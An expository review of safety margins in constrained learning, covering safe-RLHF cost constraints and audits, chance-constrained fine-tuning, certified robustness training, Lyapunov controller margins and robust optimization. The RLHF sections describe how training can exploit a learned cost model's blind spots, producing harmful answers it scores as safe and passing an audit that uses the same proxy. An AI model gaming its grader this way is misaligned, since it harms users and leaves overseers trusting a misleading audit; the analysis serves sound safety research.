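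The most likely explanation is the optimizer, since a better one could have raised helpfulness by more than the margin lowered it. HC-RLHF uses REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which generates two answers to each prompt and judges each against the other. Safe RLHF uses a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), according to both Pandit and colleagues and *BeaverTails* (2023), the source of the preference data in these experiments. PPO trains an additional network, called a critic, to predict scores. Chittepu and colleagues don't name the optimizer in their baseline runs, but they started from Safe RLHF's code and settings, and the Safe RLHF runs in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* trained a critic.

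The only way to separate the two effects is to vary the margin and hold everything else fixed. Chittepu and colleagues say that ρ₁ = 4 and ρ₂ = 2 gave a good balance between safety and helpfulness, but report no results for other values.

The judge is also a problem. A later paper, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), reports that GPT-4o-mini's separate ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for a dedicated reward model and cost model. A judge that mostly rates general quality will tend to favour the same method on both criteria, so it is poor at detecting a trade-off between them.

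That later paper has better evidence on how extra margin affects helpfulness. Its method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and uses the reward minus λ times the cost to steer which answers it gives. In the simplest version, the model writes several answers and LARA picks the one with the highest combined score. LARA uses a small set of prompts to find the λ at which the average cost just meets the limit. For Llama3.2-3B, this λ was 0.6. Adding margin by raising λ to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and made the answers only slightly less harmful, at least when dedicated reward and cost models did the scoring.

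Chittepu and colleagues also suggest deriving the margin from data by resampling the calibration prompts many times, finding λ for each resample, and using one of the higher values. They don't analyze how well this works, but it would at least tie the margin to the measured uncertainty in λ, unlike hand-picked multipliers such as 4 and 2.

### One cost model for training and audit

The audit uses new prompts, but it scores the answers with the same cost model that training optimized against. HC-RLHF therefore guarantees only that the average *learned* cost is probably below τ. This guarantee accounts for sampling error in that average but not for proxy error. The 30 trials also used the cost model to decide what was unsafe, so they don't measure proxy error either.

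Learned cost models make systematic mistakes. Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF's cost model on a question from a novelist who wanted to know how a character could pick a lock. The answer said this isn't realistic without a lockpick and recommended a locksmith, but the cost model scored it as unsafe. It also gave an unsafe score to a refusal to help someone extract data from government databases, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". Pandit and colleagues conclude that the model reacts to keywords more than to meaning, and warn that harmful answers without the keywords can be scored as safe.

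Pandit and colleagues trace another mistake to the rankings. When annotators rank two harmless answers, the loss raises the cost of the less safe one. Five answers to a prompt produce ten such comparisons but only five safety labels, and they construct an example in which the comparisons outweigh the labels and a harmless answer ends up with a positive cost. HC-RLHF's cost model has no safety labels to counteract the comparisons.

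False alarms mainly make the system less helpful. Missed harms are worse, because training can exploit them, as with the grader that overlooked polite harmful advice. Increasing K doesn't prevent this, since the model can meet a stricter limit on learned cost by giving more of the harmful answers that the cost model misses. To catch these answers, the audit needs a different measure of harm, such as human readers or a classifier trained on other data. Training against an ensemble of cost models might also make the errors harder to exploit.

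The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts used in the audit. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful requests may become more common after release and that users may reword them to avoid detection.

### Narrowing the spread

A model can also meet HC-RLHF's training constraint by making its costs more uniform. Suppose K = 0.5 and τ = 0. A model with an average cost of −5 and a standard deviation of 12 violates the constraint, because −5 + 6 = 1. A model with an average cost of −4 and a standard deviation of 6 satisfies it, because −4 + 3 = −1. Both models would pass the audit, although the second model's answers are more harmful on average.

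This may not be a fault, because a user who worries about how often the model gives harmful answers might well prefer the second model. If costs follow a normal distribution, 25% of the second model's answers have a cost above zero, against 34% of the first's. Under the same assumption, the training constraint keeps the share of answers with a cost above τ to at most 31% when K is 0.50, and at most 17% when K is 0.97. The audit has no such effect, since a model whose average cost is 0.02 standard deviations below τ can pass with 49% of its answers above τ.

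The trouble is that unusually safe answers also add to the spread. In HC-RLHF's training signal, the penalty on an answer increases with its cost at a rate of

λ × (1 + K × (C − mean(C)) / sd(C)).

With K = 0.5, the rate for an answer two standard deviations more harmful than average is twice the rate for an average answer, which is sensible. But the rate is negative for answers more than 1/K standard deviations safer than average, so among those answers, safer ones get larger penalties. If costs are normally distributed, this affects about 2% of answers when K is 0.50 and about 15% when K is 0.97.

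*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* compares whole cost distributions instead of their average and spread. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the trained model and the starting model from lowest to highest and measures how much lower the trained model's cost is at each point, counting any increase as zero. The average reduction must be at least 10, and the designer can give more weight to the harmful end or count only the worst tenth.

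Because increases count as zero, a model could satisfy the unweighted version by cutting the costs of the safest half of its answers by 20 while the other half got worse. Chittepu and colleagues note that the formal guarantee holds only if no costs increase, and say that increases usually fade as training converges. The cost model rated 97% of answers safe for the version that counts only the worst tenth, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but that version was less helpful. Three versions that put more weight on the harmful end without ignoring the rest reached 96% and about matched Safe RLHF's helpfulness. Safe RLHF again used a different optimizer, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the constraint.

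### Limiting how often the model gets worse

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) constrains a frequency directly. It addresses a different problem, which is that fine-tuning a model on a new task can undo its earlier safety training. The method uses 5,000 prompts with safe replies and measures how far the log-likelihood of each reply falls below its value before fine-tuning. The drop may exceed 0.1 for at most 5% of the examples, a type of limit that operations researchers call a chance constraint.

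A limit on the average loss still allows high losses on some examples. If the average has to stay below 1, for instance, 9% of the examples can each have a loss of 11, provided the rest have a loss of 0.

Gradient-based training can't use a simple count of violations, because the count changes in jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smoother quantity that is never smaller than the count. With their settings, each example contributes ten times its loss, or nothing if the safe reply has become more likely, and the average contribution can be at most 0.05. An example with a loss of 0.1 contributes 1, and one with a loss of 0.5 contributes 5. If just 1% of examples had a loss of 0.5, they would reach the limit on their own, even though it nominally allows 5% of examples to be violations. The substitution therefore builds in a margin. It also prevents improvements on easy examples from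 offsetting failures elsewhere, because no contribution is negative.

This margin doesn't account for sampling error, even though each training step estimates the constraint from only ten safety examples. Entesari and Fazlyab propose an additional buffer for sampling error but give no rule for its size.

They tested the method under harsh conditions, with harmful examples making up half of the fine-tuning data. A separate classifier judged the models' answers to 700 harmful prompts. The table gives the results for Qwen-3.5-4B when the new task was grade-school mathematics.

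| Model | Harmful answers | Accuracy on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on the task | 35% | 17% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64% | 63% |
| Chance-constrained fine-tuning | 36% | 27% |

The constraint kept harm at its earlier level but removed most of the gain in accuracy. On an easier task, judging whether film reviews are positive, it lowered accuracy by less than 2 points and kept harmful answers at 34%, compared with 55% for ordinary fine-tuning.

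When Chittepu and colleagues varied τ for HC-RLHF, they reported whether each model was safe but not how helpful it was. Entesari and Fazlyab also varied the strictness of their limit, and they measured both harm and accuracy. The exact limit hardly mattered on the film reviews. As the permitted share of violations rose from 1% to 20%, harmful answers stayed between 30% and 32%, with no clear trend, and accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. The limit might matter more on the mathematics task, where safety and accuracy conflicted.

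The 5% limit applies to the likelihood of prewritten safe replies, which turned out to be a weak proxy for harm. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier judged 55% of answers harmful before the initial training on the safe replies, 79% after it, and 78% to 79% after chance-constrained fine-tuning. The constraint therefore preserved the safety of the model it started from, but that model already gave mostly harmful answers. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that future versions apply the limit to the model's own answers, as scored by a reward model. That would be closer to the harm users encounter, but it would still rely on a learned score that training can exploit.

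## Training neural networks for formal verification

The audits described so far estimate a rate, a cost or a gain from a sample. For some properties of a neural network, an auditor can use a mathematical proof instead. Of these properties, researchers have studied robustness the most. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify it. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that no change up to a given size, ε, will alter the network's prediction.

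The usual definition of robustness lets every pixel change by up to ε, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. In operations research, the set of permitted changes would be called an uncertainty set. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. A sound verifier never approves an image if a permitted change could alter its classification (a false acceptance), but it often fails to prove that a robust image is robust (a false rejection).

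The natural inflation factor here is the training radius divided by the audit radius. Researchers have had good results with factors as high as 2 and as low as 0.05.

### Interval bounds

Suppose a network has one input, x, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x).

The correct class leads its rival by 1.5 − h₁ − h₂, and the prediction is right as long as this lead is positive. The original input is x = 0 and ε is 1, so x can lie anywhere from −1 to 1.

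Interval bound propagation (IBP) pushes this range through the network one layer at a time. Each hidden neuron can take values from 0 to 1, so IBP bounds the lead below by 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is negative, so IBP can't prove the prediction robust. But h₁ reaches 1 only when x = 1, and h₂ only when x = −1, so they can't both be 1 at once. The true minimum lead is 0.5, so the prediction is robust. IBP's bound is too low because it computes each neuron's range separately and ignores that both depend on x.

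A complete verifier, which can settle every case given enough time, would split the problem in two. If x is positive, h₂ is zero and the lead is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. The negative case is symmetric. However, each neuron that might be either on or off can double the number of cases. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, allowed up to 1,000 seconds of verification per image. IBP takes about as long as running the network twice, according to *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018). Training has to compute a bound for every image many times, so it uses the fast, loose bound and leaves the slow, precise one for the audit.

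Certified training minimizes the network's loss at the worst ends of the intervals. Without it, the audit usually fails, even for networks that are probably robust. In the benchmark, a network trained only against simulated attacks correctly classified 72% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at ε = 2/255. But the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images in the time allowed.

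Networks trained with IBP adapt until the loose bound is nearly exact. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues found that IBP failed to certify 8.21% of images at ε = 0.3, compared with 8.05% for a near-exact solver. But this adaptation reduces accuracy. A neuron that stays at zero adds nothing to the width of the intervals, so training tends to switch neurons off. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) reports that 26% of neurons were active in a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP, compared with 37% in one trained against attacks. In the benchmark, IBP training at 2/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 91% to 67%.

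### Training at a larger radius than the audit

Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks of three sizes at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then audited each network at many radii. For each audit radius, the table gives the network with the lowest certified error (100% minus certified accuracy). Clean error is the error on unaltered images.

| Audit radius | Best training radius | Inflation factor | Clean error | Certified error |
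|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.06% | 2.23% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.66% | 4.48% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 1.66% | 8.05% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.66% | 14.88% |

The factor falls in the last two rows only because 0.4 was the largest training radius they tried. They also picked the winners on the test set, which makes the reported errors slightly too low. The margin did little harm on this easy dataset, where a network with no robustness training had a clean error of 0.65%.

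Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, also trained at a radius of 0.2 for an audit at 0.1 and at 0.4 for an audit at 0.3. The first network had a clean error of 1.16% and a certified error of 2.05%, and the second had 2.33% and 6.90%. They chose the larger radii to reduce overfitting. A network that is only just robust on its training images is often not robust on new ones, so this margin covers sampling error, as the doubled interval does in Seldonian algorithms. On CIFAR-10, training at 1.1 times the audit's radius made little difference, and they used the audit's radius.

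*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) tested training radii 1.1 and 1.2 times the audit radius, which was 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It used adversarial training, which searches within the training radius for the most damaging change to each image and trains on the changed image. Some networks also learned from 500,000 extra unlabelled images.

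| Inflation factor | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy, extra images | Accuracy under attack, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.9% | 50.8% | 90.9% | 58.4% |
| 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% | 90.2% | 58.7% |
| 1.2 | 83.6% | 51.8% | 89.4% | 58.8% |

These figures come from attacks, not proofs. An image counts as robust if a fixed set of attacks fails to change the network's classification of it. Unlike a verifier, this kind of audit can therefore accept an image that is not robust, and a stronger attack could lower the score. In the same experiments, a network trained by another method scored 71% against a weak attack and 61% against stronger ones.

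Without the extra images, the larger radius raised accuracy under attack by about one percentage point and lowered clean accuracy by one to three. With them, the gain was only 0.3 or 0.4 points, close to the variation between runs of about 0.25 points. The comparison also slightly favours the larger radii, because the first row averages ten runs while each of the others reports the better of two. A larger radius did not similarly help TRADES, a training method that already balances clean accuracy against robustness explicitly. TRADES reached 51.9% accuracy under attack at a factor of 1.

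### Training on smaller boxes

With IBP, the training bound is often far more pessimistic than the audit. In the two-neuron example, the audit gives a minimum lead of 0.5, while IBP gives −0.5. Training with IBP at the audit's radius (an inflation factor of 1) therefore adds a large unintended margin. In this network, halving the training radius (a factor of 0.5) removes that margin. With x between −0.5 and 0.5, IBP gives a minimum lead of 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is the true minimum at the full radius.

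SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), a method from Müller and colleagues, makes better use of this slack. It first runs an attack to find the most damaging permitted change. It then draws a small box around that point, shifts the box if necessary to keep it within the permitted region, and applies IBP only to the box. In the example, the attack might find x = 1. A box with a tenth of the full radius would then run from 0.8 to 1, where h₂ is always zero, so IBP gives the exact minimum of 0.5.

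In real networks, the excess width builds up as the intervals pass through many layers. Müller and colleagues found that most linear layers widened the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. They also proved that when a layer's inputs are more often negative than positive, as in trained networks, the average width coming out of its neurons grows more than proportionally with the width going in. Shrinking the box therefore reduces the excess more than proportionally.

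SABR's small box can miss the worst change if the attack puts the box in the wrong place, so the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper limit on the worst-case loss. As with the Seldonian algorithms, this doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because the verifier later checks the whole region.

Mao and colleagues compared the methods using the same network design and verifier, and tuned each method carefully. Besides IBP and SABR, the table includes MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted average of the overly optimistic loss under attack and the overly pessimistic IBP loss. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. TinyImageNet is a harder set of photographs with 200 categories.

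| Dataset and audit radius | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5%, 56.0% | 77.9%, 63.6% | 78.8%, 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5%, 35.3% | 52.7%, 35.3% | 54.3%, 35.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5%, 93.8% | 98.7%, 93.7% | 98.7%, 93.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8%, 19.8% | 30.6%, 21.0% | 36.0%, 27.7% |

At the small CIFAR-10 radius, removing some of the pessimism improved clean accuracy by about 10 points and certified accuracy by about 8. At the large radius, clean accuracy still improved but certified accuracy barely changed. Mao and colleagues also measured how strongly each method had constrained its network by comparing the width of the IBP intervals with the best possible width. The less constrained networks always had higher certified accuracy at small radii, but there was no clear relationship at large radii, and they warn that loosening the constraint carelessly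 can hurt performance.

The methods in those comparisons differ in several ways. Müller and colleagues varied only the size of SABR's box, from 1.25% to 100% of the audit radius, and audited the CIFAR-10 networks with three verifiers. When the audit used IBP, certified accuracy fell quickly as the box shrank. When it used a precise verifier, certified accuracy rose at first, then fell once the boxes became too small. The best box size therefore depends on how much more precise the audit is than the training bound, and shrinking the box doesn't help if the audit uses the same loose bound.

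This seems to conflict with the MNIST results, where a factor of 2 beat a factor of 1 even though the audit was near-exact. The two adjustments probably correct different errors. On MNIST, the larger radius compensated for overfitting, and the extra strictness lowered clean accuracy by about half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the looseness of IBP was lowering accuracy by more than 20 points, so reducing it could help far more. MTL-IBP can make both corrections at once. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it reduces the weight on the IBP loss and runs its training attacks at a larger radius than the audit's.

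Small boxes have also helped outside classification, in training variational autoencoders, which compress data and reconstruct it. In preliminary tests, *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) found that boxes with a tenth of the attack radius improved both ordinary and certified performance, with the larger gain in ordinary performance.

At large radii, the design of the network can matter more than the margin. Müller and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 40.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for SortNet, a 2022 design with robustness built into its structure. This is five percentage points higher than the best result in the 2025 benchmark, which covers training methods for conventional networks.

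### The paradox of certified training

Using a tighter training bound to remove the excess pessimism often lowers certified accuracy, a result that researchers call the paradox of certified training. CROWN-IBP, for example, tightens the interval bounds with linear approximations, but in the benchmark it certified 32.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, compared with 35.3% for plain IBP.

Mao and colleagues, citing earlier studies, attribute the paradox to optimization. Tighter bounds can make the training loss discontinuous and highly sensitive to small changes in the weights, so the optimizer finds a worse network despite a better estimate of the worst case. The paradox isn't universal, since CROWN-IBP beat plain IBP by about one point on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by more than two on TinyImageNet. SABR largely avoids the problem by applying the easily optimized bound to a smaller region.

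Even plain IBP is hard to optimize at the full radius from the start. Gowal and colleagues (2018) started training at a radius of zero and raised it gradually. Without this schedule, none of their MNIST networks for ε = 0.4 exceeded 11.35% accuracy, roughly the accuracy of guessing.

### A separate radius for each image

A single training radius is too large for some images and too small for others. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) gives each image its own radius. At every step, its method, ACERT, searches for the largest radius, up to a fixed maximum, at which IBP can still certify the image, and trains at that radius. This tends to increase the radius that the next search finds. Misclassified images get a radius of zero, so the network trains on them in the ordinary way.

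On CIFAR-10, at 75% clean accuracy, the average certified radius was 18% of the maximum, compared with 9% for a tuned version of Shi and colleagues' method. On TinyImageNet, at 38% clean accuracy, the figures were 14% and 7%. These averages count partial robustness, which an audit at a single radius does not, so the advantage could be smaller in such an audit. Nurlanov and colleagues audited every method with IBP, which puts SABR at a disadvantage because its networks need a more precise verifier.

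### Changes outside the permitted set

Every method in this section protects against changes of at most ε per pixel. These changes are a proxy for the ones a user cares about, which might include blur, fog or a different camera. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption that were not used in training. Certified training helped with some and hurt with others, and it failed on changes in brightness. Training at ε = 0.3 instead of 0.1 made little difference for most corruptions. A larger radius adds margin against larger changes of the same kind, but it doesn't dependably protect against other kinds.

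### Margins from Lipschitz constants

A designer can calculate the necessary margin for a learned controller, such as a neural network that steers a drone. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, V, which assigns every state a nonnegative number. If V falls by at least some fixed amount at every step until the system reaches a target region, the system must eventually get there. For systems with random disturbances, designers use a supermartingale, which only has to fall on average. The probability that it ever climbs to k times its starting value is at most 1/k.

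Let d(x) be the change in V over one step from state x. The proof needs d to be negative at every state outside the target, but a computer can evaluate it only at a finite grid of points. A Lipschitz constant, L, bridges the gaps. It is a limit on how fast d can change, so that moving a distance r changes d by at most L × r. If every state lies within r of a grid point, it is enough to check that

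d < −L × r

at all the grid points. A controller trained only until d was just below zero would fail this check, so training has to aim for −L × r or lower. Because the check involves no sampling, training and the audit can even use the same grid. The optimizer's curse doesn't arise.

In a simple example, a system has a single state, x, between −1 and 1, and the controller's action, u, moves the state to x + u. The target is any x within 0.1 of zero. Training produces the controller u = −0.5x, which halves the distance to zero at each step. With V = |x|, the change in V at each step is d = −0.5|x|. Outside the target, d is closest to zero at the target's edge, where it is −0.05.

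For complicated networks, designers usually compute L by combining the constants of the parts:

L = L_V × (L_f × (1 + L_π) + 1),

where L_V, L_f and L_π limit how fast V, the system and the controller can change. Here they are 1, 1 and 0.5, so L = 2.5. The true constant for d is only 0.5. Like IBP, the formula ignores the connections between the parts.

With grid points 0.1 apart, every state is within 0.05 of a grid point, so the required margin is 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. The controller's margin is only 0.05 at the edge of the target, so it fails the audit even though it works. With points 0.02 apart, the required margin falls to 0.025 and the controller passes. The 2.5 is an overestimate of the Lipschitz constant, and with the true value the controller would have passed on the coarser grid. A grid five times finer takes little extra computation with one state variable, but with six it has more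 than 15,000 times as many points. Designers can also train V and the controller to have smaller Lipschitz constants, which reduces the required margin without adding points.

An optimizer could satisfy a margin fixed in advance at, say, 0.125 just by scaling up V. Multiplying V by ten also multiplies d by ten, without changing how the controller behaves. The calculated margin prevents this because L grows by the same factor.

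The calculation covers the gaps between grid points, but it assumes the model of the system is exact. If the real next state can differ from the model's prediction by up to e, the margin has to grow by L_V × e. In the example, an error of 0.01 raises the margin from 0.025 to 0.035, and the controller still passes. An error of 0.03 raises it to 0.055, so the controller would need a finer grid to pass. With an error of 0.05 or more, no grid is fine enough.

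## Robust optimization and the price of protection

The controller in the last example needed extra margin because its model of the system might be wrong. Operations researchers face the same problem when they plan production, deliveries or investments. They compute the best plan from estimated weights, costs and demands, but the plan has to work with the true ones. Because the best plan usually leaves no slack in some constraints, small errors in the estimates can make it violate them. In PILOT4, a linear program from a standard test collection, random errors of at most 0.1% in the coefficients of one constraint cause the computed plan to violate it half the time. The average shortfall is 125% of the required amount.

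*Robust optimization* accepts only plans that stay within their limits for every value of the data in a chosen *uncertainty set*. The size of the set determines the margin, since a plan must leave more of each limit unused when the set is larger.

### Full protection

A. L. Soyster published the most cautious version of robust optimization in 1973. Each uncertain coefficient has a range, and the plan must work even if all the coefficients take their worst values at once.

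*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) measures how much value this caution loses in a knapsack problem. The planner chooses among 200 items to get the most value within a weight limit of 4,000. The recorded weights range from 20 to 29, and each may be wrong by up to 10%. If the records are exact, the best selection is worth 5,592. Soyster's method treats every item as 10% heavier than recorded, which lowers the best value to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%.

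The plan would need that much room only if every chosen item were 10% too heavy at once, which practically never happens if the errors are independent.

### A budget of uncertainty

Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose a number Γ, the budget of uncertainty, and protect the plan against any Γ coefficients taking their worst values. For a constraint that limits a total to b, the robust version is

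estimated total + the Γ largest possible increases ≤ b.

Suppose four chosen items could exceed their recorded weights by 3, 2, 2 and 1 units. With a budget of Γ = 1, the planner reserves 3 units. The reserve rises to 5 with Γ = 2 and to 8, which is full protection, with Γ = 4. A fractional budget counts part of the next item, so Γ = 2.5 reserves 6. The reserve depends on which items the plan includes, but a few additional variables and linear constraints can express it, so a linear program remains linear.

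The plan certainly works if no more than Γ coefficients differ from their estimates. If more of them do, the probability of a violation is still at most about

1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n),

where n is the number of uncertain coefficients. This bound assumes that the errors are independent, that each is as likely to be high as low by any given amount, and that none goes outside its range. Under those conditions high and low errors mostly cancel, and the total error typically grows with √n, while the worst case grows with n. For n = 200 and Γ = 37, the expression in brackets is 2.55 and the bound is 0.55%.

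| Γ | Bound on the chance of overload | Best value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 5,592 | 0 |
| 2.8 | 45% | 5,585 | 0.13% |
| 14.1 | 18% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 59.4 | 0.002% | 5,456 | 2.43% |
| 82.0 | 5 in a billion | 5,408 | 3.29% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Giving up 1.5% of the value reduces the risk of overload from about 50% to below 1%. The remaining 4% loss protects against events that are already negligibly likely under the independence assumption.

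Larger problems need proportionally less protection. To bring the bound down to 1%, Γ has to be about 8.4 for 10 uncertain coefficients (84% of them), 34 for 200 (17%), and 105 for 2,000 (5%).

Even these budgets are larger than needed for most kinds of error, because the bound has to hold for the worst distribution that meets its assumptions. By a rough calculation, Γ = 37 reserves about 105 units of weight in the knapsack. If each error is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the total error has a standard deviation of about 18 units, so only an error of nearly six standard deviations would overload the knapsack. A planner who has data on past errors can use it to set a smaller margin.

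### Sampling the constraints

The simplest way to use data is to collect N cases, or scenarios, and find the best plan that respects the limits in all of them. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, developed this idea into what is now called the scenario approach. The plan may still fail in new cases, so the planner needs to know how often that will happen.

Campi and Garatti found the best possible general answer in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008). Suppose a plan consists of d numbers, and the planner can tolerate failure in a share ε of cases. The probability that the plan fails more often than that is at most the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For many problems the two probabilities are equal.

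The proof works because at most d scenarios determine the plan, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. The others are, in effect, test cases that the plan has passed, so the scenario approach has something like a built-in audit, and d measures how far the plan can overfit. The theorem requires convex constraints, meaning that any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Neural network training doesn't meet this condition.

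Three numbers (a slope, a height and a width) define the narrowest straight strip that contains 1,650 random points. With about 99.999% confidence, this strip covers at least 99% of the distribution that produced the points. With ten variables and the same confidence, a planner needs 581 scenarios to limit failures to 5%, and 2,942 to limit them to 1%. An earlier bound required 1,344 and 8,675 scenarios for the same limits.

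The only margin to choose here is the number of scenarios. More scenarios make the plan safer but less valuable. In the least favourable problems, the plan fails in a share d/(N + 1) of cases on average, which is 1.7% for ten variables and 581 scenarios. This average is below the permitted 5% because the number of scenarios is set high enough to make it nearly certain that the plan stays within the limit.

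*Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2017) lowers the price of protection by adding a separate test. The planner makes a plan using N scenarios, tests it on fresh ones, and starts again if the plan fails. By Campi and Garatti's formula, about 190 scenarios give at least an even chance that a ten-variable plan will violate its constraints with probability at most 5%. With a perfectly accurate test, the planner would therefore need at most two rounds on average. A real test makes mistakes, and every extra round gives another bad plan a chance to pass, so Calafiore works out how the number of rounds depends on the sizes of both samples and on the guarantee the planner wants.

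### Sizing a set on held-out data

The number of scenarios grows in proportion to the number of variables. Hong, Huang and Lam (2017), in *Learning-based Robust Optimization*, avoid this by using data to build an uncertainty set. They split the data in two and use the first part to learn the set's shape, for example an ellipsoid that follows the correlations. They then measure how far each case in the second part lies from the centre, and expand the ellipsoid until it reaches one of the farthest cases.

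Fifty-nine held-out cases are enough to size an uncertainty set that covers 95% of future cases with 95% confidence. If the set extends to the farthest of the 59, it covers too little only when all 59 fall within the nearest 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The required number of cases doesn't depend on the number of variables, whereas the scenario approach needs 181 cases with 5 variables and 2,331 with 100 for the same guarantee.

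The guarantee holds for any shape, but a poorly chosen shape can lose much of the best achievable value. Hong and colleagues simulated problems with normally distributed data and a known best value. The table shows the average share of that value lost by each method. The third column uses a basic ellipsoid, and the fourth uses a refinement explained below.

| Variables | Cases | Basic set | Reconstructed set | Scenario approach |
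|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 120 | 0.6% | 0.2% | too few cases |
| 50 | 120 | 3.5% | 1.4% | too few cases |
| 100 | 120 | 30% | 7% | too few cases |
| 100 | 2,331 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The limit on failures was 5% of cases. In 96% of runs with 120 cases and 11 variables, the scenario approach returned a plan that exceeded this limit. With 100 variables, it found no finite solution. The basic set was too conservative, with plans that failed in about 0.01% of cases or fewer.

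*Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty* (Lam and Qian, 2019) explains why such sets are too large. For a single linear constraint and normally distributed data, a plan stays within its limit 95% of the time if it leaves room for 1.64 standard deviations of the total. An ellipsoid that contains 95% of all outcomes has to extend much farther, because it covers deviations in every direction, including those that don't affect the plan. Its radius is 4.4 standard deviations with 11 uncertain quantities and 11.2 with 100. The inflation factor therefore rises from 2.7 to 6.8, even though the planner hasn't chosen to be more careful.

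Reconstruction removes much of this waste. Hong and colleagues first solve the problem with a rough set, using only the first part of the data. They then replace the ellipsoid with the set of outcomes that the first plan could handle, adjust its size on the held-out part, and solve again. The new set's shape depends only on directions that matter to the plan. The guarantee still holds because the held-out data didn't affect that shape. In most of the simulations, the reconstructed plans exceeded the 5% limit in 3% to 5% of runs, close to the failure rate that the guarantee allowed.

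### Choosing the least conservative plan that passes

A planner could also skip the theory, compute plans at many levels of conservatism, and choose the most valuable plan that passes on a validation set. The radius sets the level for an ellipsoid, and the number of scenarios sets it for the scenario approach. But using the validation set to choose among plans brings back the optimizer's curse.

Lam and Qian tested this on a ten-variable problem in which a plan had to satisfy its constraint in at least 90% of cases. They used half of 200 cases to compute plans at 50 radii and the other half to choose among them. Without a margin, the chosen plan only had to succeed in 90 of the 100 validation cases. Over 1,000 repetitions, 23% of the chosen plans missed the true requirement. With 500 cases, 22% still missed it, because the search settles closer to the limit when there is more data.

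Their remedy adds a margin to the validation test, and they compare two ways of setting it. The more cautious way protects all 50 estimates at once. It simulates their correlated errors and uses the 95th percentile of the largest error, much as CSPI-MT does for its cutoffs. The other uses 1.64 standard errors, as if there were only one plan to test. Under this second margin, a plan with 100 validation cases has to succeed in 94 of them.

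The smaller margin can work because the plans form a sequence from least to most cautious. With enough data, only plans very close to the limit are in doubt, and those plans are so alike that their errors are almost the same, so testing them is nearly equivalent to testing one plan. Lam and Qian prove that the smaller margin gives the promised confidence as the validation set grows, under assumptions that include a smooth or piecewise smooth sequence.

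The table compares these margins with a standard worst-case formula for the radius and, in the last two columns, with the basic scenario approach. Each cell gives the plan's average value, then how often it met the requirement, for which the target is 95%.

| Margin | Ellipsoid, 200 cases | Ellipsoid, 500 cases | Scenarios, 200 cases | Scenarios, 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case theory or all scenarios | 3.57, 100% | 3.57, 100% | 3.90, 99.7% | 3.28, 100% |
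| All plans at once | 4.20, 98.5% | 4.58, 99.6% | 4.31, 94.0% | 4.10, 98.7% |
| As if one plan | 4.43, 97.5% | 4.80, 98.8% | 4.46, 85.1% | 4.30, 95.6% |
| None | 5.15, 76.9% | 5.34, 77.9% | 4.91, 44.7% | 4.69, 62.0% |

For the ellipsoid with 200 cases, the single-plan margin met the target and gave 24% more value than worst-case theory. The theory had an advantage in this comparison because it used the true average and covariance of the data, which the other methods had to estimate.

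The smaller, single-plan margin missed its target in the scenario tests with 200 cases. Lam and Qian used 150 of the cases to compute plans and only 50 for validation. In about 6% of runs, even the plan that used all 150 scenarios was unacceptable, so there may have been no acceptable plan to choose during validation. They also suspect that 50 cases are too few for an argument that relies on large samples. With 250 cases for each step, the margin reached its target again.

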